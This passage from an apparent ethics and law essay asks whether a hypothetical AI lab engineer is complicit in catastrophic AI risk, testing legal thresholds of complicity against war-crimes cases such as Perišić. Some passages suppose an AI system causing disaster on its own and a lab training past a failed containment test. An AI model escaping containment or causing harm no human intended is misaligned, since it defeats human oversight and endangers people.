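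Graded blame hardly changes between the tables, and Lepora and Goodin's factors show why. Suppose the catastrophe has a badness of 1,000. If the wrong is the catastrophe, one might cut Asha's responsibility to 0.1 because she gives it only a 10% chance, so her blame is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If the wrong is the danger, she is fully aware of it, so her responsibility is 1, but a 10% danger might be only a tenth as bad as the catastrophe, so her blame is 1 × 100 = 100. This assumes that the badness of a danger is proportional to its probability and that the catastrophe happens. If it doesn't happen, only the second description leaves any wrong for her to be complicit in.

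### Whether purpose fits

The tables show what each threshold implies but not which one suits engineers. A good threshold should pass four tests. It shouldn't blame too many people, such as cloud suppliers, cleaners and paying users, or excuse nearly everyone. An engineer should be able to tell beforehand where she stands, and there should be room for work that is justified. The case for each threshold therefore has four premises. For purpose they are these:

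1. Purpose doesn't blame too many people, because the lab's cleaners, its cloud supplier and its subscribers don't want anyone to come to harm. This is less secure if the wrong is the training itself. An investor wants the training to succeed as much as Asha does, and so may a subscriber who hopes for a cleverer model. Only ignorance of the danger would separate them from her, and after the public warnings of 2026 some of them aren't ignorant.
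2. It doesn't excuse nearly everyone, because it still covers a person who takes up a wrong as her own project. But nobody at the lab, from the chief executive down, wants a catastrophe, so a purpose rule applied to that wrong clears the whole company.
3. An engineer knows where she stands because she knows her own aims. She doesn't know which reading of purpose a judge will adopt, though, or whether a jury will infer purpose from her shares in the company.
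4. It leaves room for justified work such as Chen's. That is partly luck, since purpose depends on what a person wants and not on whether she is right to want it. An engineer who wants the training to succeed because the model may cure diseases has the purpose too, whatever her motive.

The second premise does not hold for the wrong that people fear most. If nobody in a company can meet a threshold, we can't use it to distinguish between the company's employees.

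### Whether knowledge with substantial effect fits

1. Requiring a substantial effect lets off the cleaner and the individual subscriber. It may not let off the cloud supplier, whose machines could matter more to the training than any one engineer. Perišić's lawyers made a similar complaint about his conviction. According to SENSE Center, they argued that if it stood, any leader who gave military aid to a foreign state at war would be guilty of aiding the crimes committed in it. A cloud supplier can reply that it knows less than the lab's staff about what the lab has found, but that reply gets weaker each time the lab publishes a warning.
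2. The rule doesn't excuse nearly everyone, since it covers Ben and, for the imposing of the risk, Asha. On the other hand, knowledge requires belief. An engineer who has talked herself into optimism escapes, while the honest pessimist at the next desk doesn't.
3. An engineer can tell where she stands because she knows what she has been told. What she can't predict is how a judge will assess her effect. Hajdin notes that the Taylor judges' examples of substantial help included expelling tenants and dismissing employees, whereas judges in an earlier Sierra Leone appeal decided that supplying arms, ammunition and vehicles used in crimes was not substantial.
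4. There is room for justified work if judges weigh the good that help does against the harm, as Hajdin proposes. They haven't adopted his proposal. As the law stands, the relief director who pays a militia meets the threshold, and so does the colleague who stays on Ben's project to protect innocent people.

The fourth premise is false under current law, but a legislature could make it true by adding a defence of reasonableness like England's. With that defence, this threshold would suit Asha's case much better than purpose does, because the argument would be about whether the risk was worth taking rather than what she hoped for.

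### Whether specific direction fits

1. Specific direction spares the cleaner and the cloud supplier that rents identical machines to everyone. It might not spare a supplier that builds a data centre to one lab's specification, even if a supplier of ordinary machines contributes more to the training.
2. It doesn't excuse nearly everyone, because Ben's adapted model is aimed at the detentions. Critics of Perišić's acquittal thought the test impossible to meet in practice. Institute for Research of Genocide Canada's *Verdicts Allow Commanders to Evade Justice* argues that only proof that he had handed over weapons and asked for crimes in return could have kept him in prison. That is an exaggeration, as the judges named other routes to conviction. But most engineers do general work, and few of them would meet the test.
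3. An engineer can tell where she stands by looking at what her work is for. Someone who relied on the Perišić ruling in 2013 would have been wrong within a year, however. Franko Simatović, the Serbian security officer, later asked for the benefit of the milder rule, since a defendant can normally claim it when the law changes. In the extract published by IRMCT, the judges refused because, in their view, specific direction had never been part of customary law.
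4. It leaves room for justified work, since research that could lead to a medicine or a fraud can continue. It leaves exactly the same room for general work that isn't justified.

The last objection is the most serious. General usefulness is sometimes a sign that work is worth doing, but people can do generally useful work for an organisation that should have stopped.

### The comparison with Perišić's army

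Someone defending Asha could say that her position is like Perišić's. He supplied shells to an army that both fought lawfully and murdered civilians, and her infrastructure supports a lab whose models write letters, find medicines and sometimes help criminals. If general aid to such an army wasn't complicity, general work on AI capabilities shouldn't be either.

ICTY's *Perisic Appeal Judgement* (2013) lists three ways prosecutors could have proved that Perišić directed aid to the crimes. They could have shown that his government's policy was to support the crimes, that he carried out a lawful policy in a way that steered aid towards them, or that he went outside the policy and supplied the criminals on his own account. The evidence pointed against the third, since he refused requests that didn't come through official channels and urged his superiors to punish staff who met such requests.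 An engineer who builds only what her managers ask for resembles him in this respect.

Asha's case differs from Perišić's in several ways, not all of which help her. The crimes in Bosnia were already happening, and the judges accepted that Perišić may have known about them. No AI catastrophe has happened, and Asha thinks one probably won't. If the catastrophe is the wrong she is accused of assisting, she has a better defence than Perišić had. He could deny only that he had aimed his help at crimes, but she can deny knowing that there would be any.

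There may also be no principal who intended the harm. Somebody chose to shell the market in Sarajevo, and prosecutors could ask whether Perišić had aimed his help at that choice. If an AI system causes a disaster that no human wanted, Asha cannot have aimed her help at anyone's choice to cause it. She would escape liability under a test of specific direction whether or not she had behaved well.

The next difference, remoteness, counts against Asha. The judges thought Perišić remote partly because the Bosnian Serb army was independent. Its commander, Ratko Mladić, had even rejected peace plans that the Yugoslav leadership urged on him. Asha works inside the organisation that creates the danger, on the project that creates it. She has less authority than Perišić, who could turn down requests for aid, but she isn't remote in the sense that led the judges to require explicit proof of direction.

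An army's lawful activities can also be separated from its crimes. The official who sends 1,000 shells can at least imagine a month in which all of them land on enemy positions. But a single training run produces both a dangerous model's medical benefits and its danger, so Asha can't say she meant her help only for the lawful part. Her defenders would have to argue that the benefits justify the danger, which is a different argument from Perišić's.

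The comparison works much better for crimes that users commit. Users are independent of the lab and most are law-abiding, though everyone at the lab knows that some are committing fraud. Here general capabilities work resembles aid to an army with lawful and unlawful uses. If anything, the engineer is in a stronger position than Perišić, because some of his supplies went to units that were committing crimes, while she does not know which users are committing fraud.

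The scale of the aid could still matter. At Perišić's appeal hearing, IWPR reported, Judge Theodor Meron asked whether aid could become so large that it must obviously have a substantial effect on crimes. The majority he later joined treated the size of the aid only as circumstantial evidence that it was specifically directed at the crimes. Meron's question arises for a company that supplies most of a lab's computing power, but hardly for one engineer among 2,000.

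### Whether awareness of a substantial likelihood fits

1. This threshold doesn't blame too many people, because few cleaners, suppliers or subscribers think a catastrophe likely. For ordinary crimes such as fraud, though, the threshold would need the same limit as knowledge, to an identifiable wrongdoer or plan.
2. It doesn't excuse nearly everyone, because it reaches worried engineers who lack the certainty that knowledge requires. For the catastrophe, though, even they would mostly escape. The median estimates in the 2023 survey, for example, are probably too low.
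3. An engineer can compare her own estimate with the threshold. Yet nobody has said what the figure is, and it may differ between courts. Coco writes that the International Criminal Court has generally demanded a high degree of certainty that a crime will result.
4. An engineer with good reasons for her work can explain them. Unlike recklessness, however, this threshold has no place for reasons. It is also hardest on conscientious people. A safety researcher who takes the job because she thinks disaster likely meets it more easily than a colleague who took the job for the salary and never thought about the danger.

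An engineer could protect herself under this rule by worrying less, which is a bad incentive for people who build dangerous systems.

### Whether graded blame fits

1. Graded blame can include many people without blaming any of them much. The trouble is that the stakes are so high that tiny shares come out large. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths, or 400,000 for each of the lab's 2,000 engineers. If one divided the deaths instead among 100 million subscribers whose fees paid for the training, each would answer for eight. A defender can reply that blame needn't rise in proportion to the number of deaths, and that most subscribers neither share Asha's estimate nor ought to.
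2. It excuses nobody who knowingly contributes to a wrong. In practice it might excuse nearly everyone, because each person can admit to a slight share and carry on as before.
3. Nobody needs exact notice of a criticism, as they do of a crime. But an engineer choosing between jobs would like to know whether people will think her slightly or seriously at fault, and fair-minded critics may not agree. Even the two calculations that gave Asha some share of the deaths from a release differed more than fourfold.
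4. It leaves room for justified work, since a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to contribute. Unfortunately, the engineer herself usually decides whether her work is justified, and she wants to keep her job.

The arithmetic in the first objection also implies that Asha is far worse than Ben, whose customer might detain a few thousand people. Hardly anyone would accept that. Multiplying probabilities by numbers of victims leaves out the fact that Ben knows particular people will suffer because of what he is making, while Asha believes that probably nobody will. A sensible judgement has to give weight to that difference.

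### Asha's own recklessness

Some people would say that complicity is the wrong charge against Asha. On this view, if she is at fault, it is for risking other people's lives through her own work, and we can judge that without settling what her employer is guilty of.

The view has advantages. Suppose the leaders honestly believe that the danger is one in a million, while Asha believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and builds the infrastructure anyway. The leaders aren't reckless, so there may be no principal wrong for her to assist. A charge of complicity then fails, but a charge of recklessness might not. The recklessness charge remains available even if the AI system does the damage on its own, because a person can be reckless with a dangerous thing that has no mind. The view also fits the law's usual preference, which Kadish set out to explain, for punishing reckless people for the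 harm they cause and not for the crimes they help with.

The first difficulty is that the 10% risk comes from the lab's whole project, not from Asha alone. Divided equally among the 2,000 engineers, her share would be one in 20,000. That is not trivial when the harm is everyone's death, but it assumes that her work adds that much danger. If she is easily replaced, her work may add almost none. She could then say that she personally took no substantial risk, and so could each of her colleagues. This problem doesn't arise with complicity, because she is accountable for joining in something the lab did as a whole.

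Other people's choices also come between Asha's work and any harm. On the traditional view of causation, an executive's free and informed decision to train the model breaks the causal chain, so her infrastructure is like a crowbar that a friend supplies to a burglar. Moore would reject that view, but a prosecutor in an English or American court would have to deal with it.

A third possibility is that she and the leaders commit the wrong together. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides the errors of an AI targeting system, an engineer who overrides its safeguards, and a general who orders the strike. All three are joint perpetrators if they act on a common plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime and each contribution is essential, meaning the plan would fail without it. Asha meets neither condition, because her lab's plan isn't virtually certain to kill anyone and her leaving would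 delay it by about an hour.

The recklessness view therefore works best when the leaders are innocent or when one person's work matters a great deal. When the leaders know what they are doing and thousands of people help them, it treats the staff as taking 2,000 separate small gambles and overlooks that they are taking one large gamble together. A critic could accuse Asha both of taking her own small gamble and of joining the large one, as long as he doesn't count the same 10% against her twice.

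### Changing Asha's case

Suppose Asha puts the danger at 0.1% instead of 10%. She still can't call it negligible, but her lab's work becomes easier to justify. If a year's delay would lead to ten million deaths through slower medical progress, as supposed earlier, then even a delay that removed the danger completely would cause more deaths than it prevented. At 10%, a small reduction in the danger would justify the same delay. These estimates count only people now alive, and including future generations would favour caution. Based on these estimates, Asha can reasonably think that her lab is doing nothing wrong. If she is mistaken and the real danger is 10%, the lab is doing wrong but she doesn't know it, so she isn't a knowing accomplice. She might still be negligent if she reached her figure carelessly.

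If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, only the verdict under substantial likelihood changes, from "probably not" to "yes". She still doesn't know that the catastrophe will happen, because 50% is far from practical certainty, and she doesn't want it to happen. If the wrong is imposing the danger, she already met most of the thresholds at 10%. Her moral blame rises sharply, however, because it is hard to imagine what could justify helping to train a system she thinks is as likely as not to cause a catastrophe. She would need to believe that her presence makes the catastrophe much less likely.

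Asha's job can matter more than her estimate. Suppose a customer asks for a version of the model without its safeguards against designing dangerous pathogens, and she builds it. If she knows that he plans an attack, she is in Ben's position, and her views about superintelligence are irrelevant. If she doesn't know his plans, Hajdin's distinction between dangerous and generic goods counts against her. He describes how an arms dealer named Kouwenhoven was convicted although nobody had tied his weapons to particular crimes. Hajdin explains that supplying such goods raises the risk of crime whether or not the buyer uses them. He would still allow a justification in some cases, and a government laboratory testing its defences might have one.

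Coco's example goes further. A software engineer at a state intelligence agency writes an algorithm to promote inflammatory posts about a minority, knowing that this will increase persecution. Coco thinks the engineer may be guilty of instigation, which means prompting other people to commit crimes. Like what Asha wrote for her customer's order, the algorithm was written for its dangerous feature. Specific direction left the verdict on Asha open when she built general infrastructure, but here it would be easy to establish. A prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge.

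Finally, suppose the lab has promised not to train any model above a certain level until its containment system passes a test. An internal report records that the system failed and that managers went ahead. Asha reads the report and returns to work. Her estimate is still 10%, but the case against her is much stronger, because she now knows from a documented decision, and not just her own forecast, that the lab is acting wrongly. The leaders can't easily claim that they thought the danger negligible, since they treated it as serious when they made the promise. The wrong is also narrower than "building AI", so she can't answer by listing the technology's benefits.

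Her next actions matter more than the reading. If she keeps the new run going for months, she is helping with a wrong whose nature she knows, and under Hajdin's approach a supplier in her position should stop. Failing to report the breach to outsiders would be a weaker basis for a charge of aiding. Hajdin notes that appeal judges did not think army commander Vladimir Lazarević's failure to investigate and punish his soldiers' crimes had a substantial effect on those crimes. But Asha's daily work is an act, and the run would stop if no one did it.
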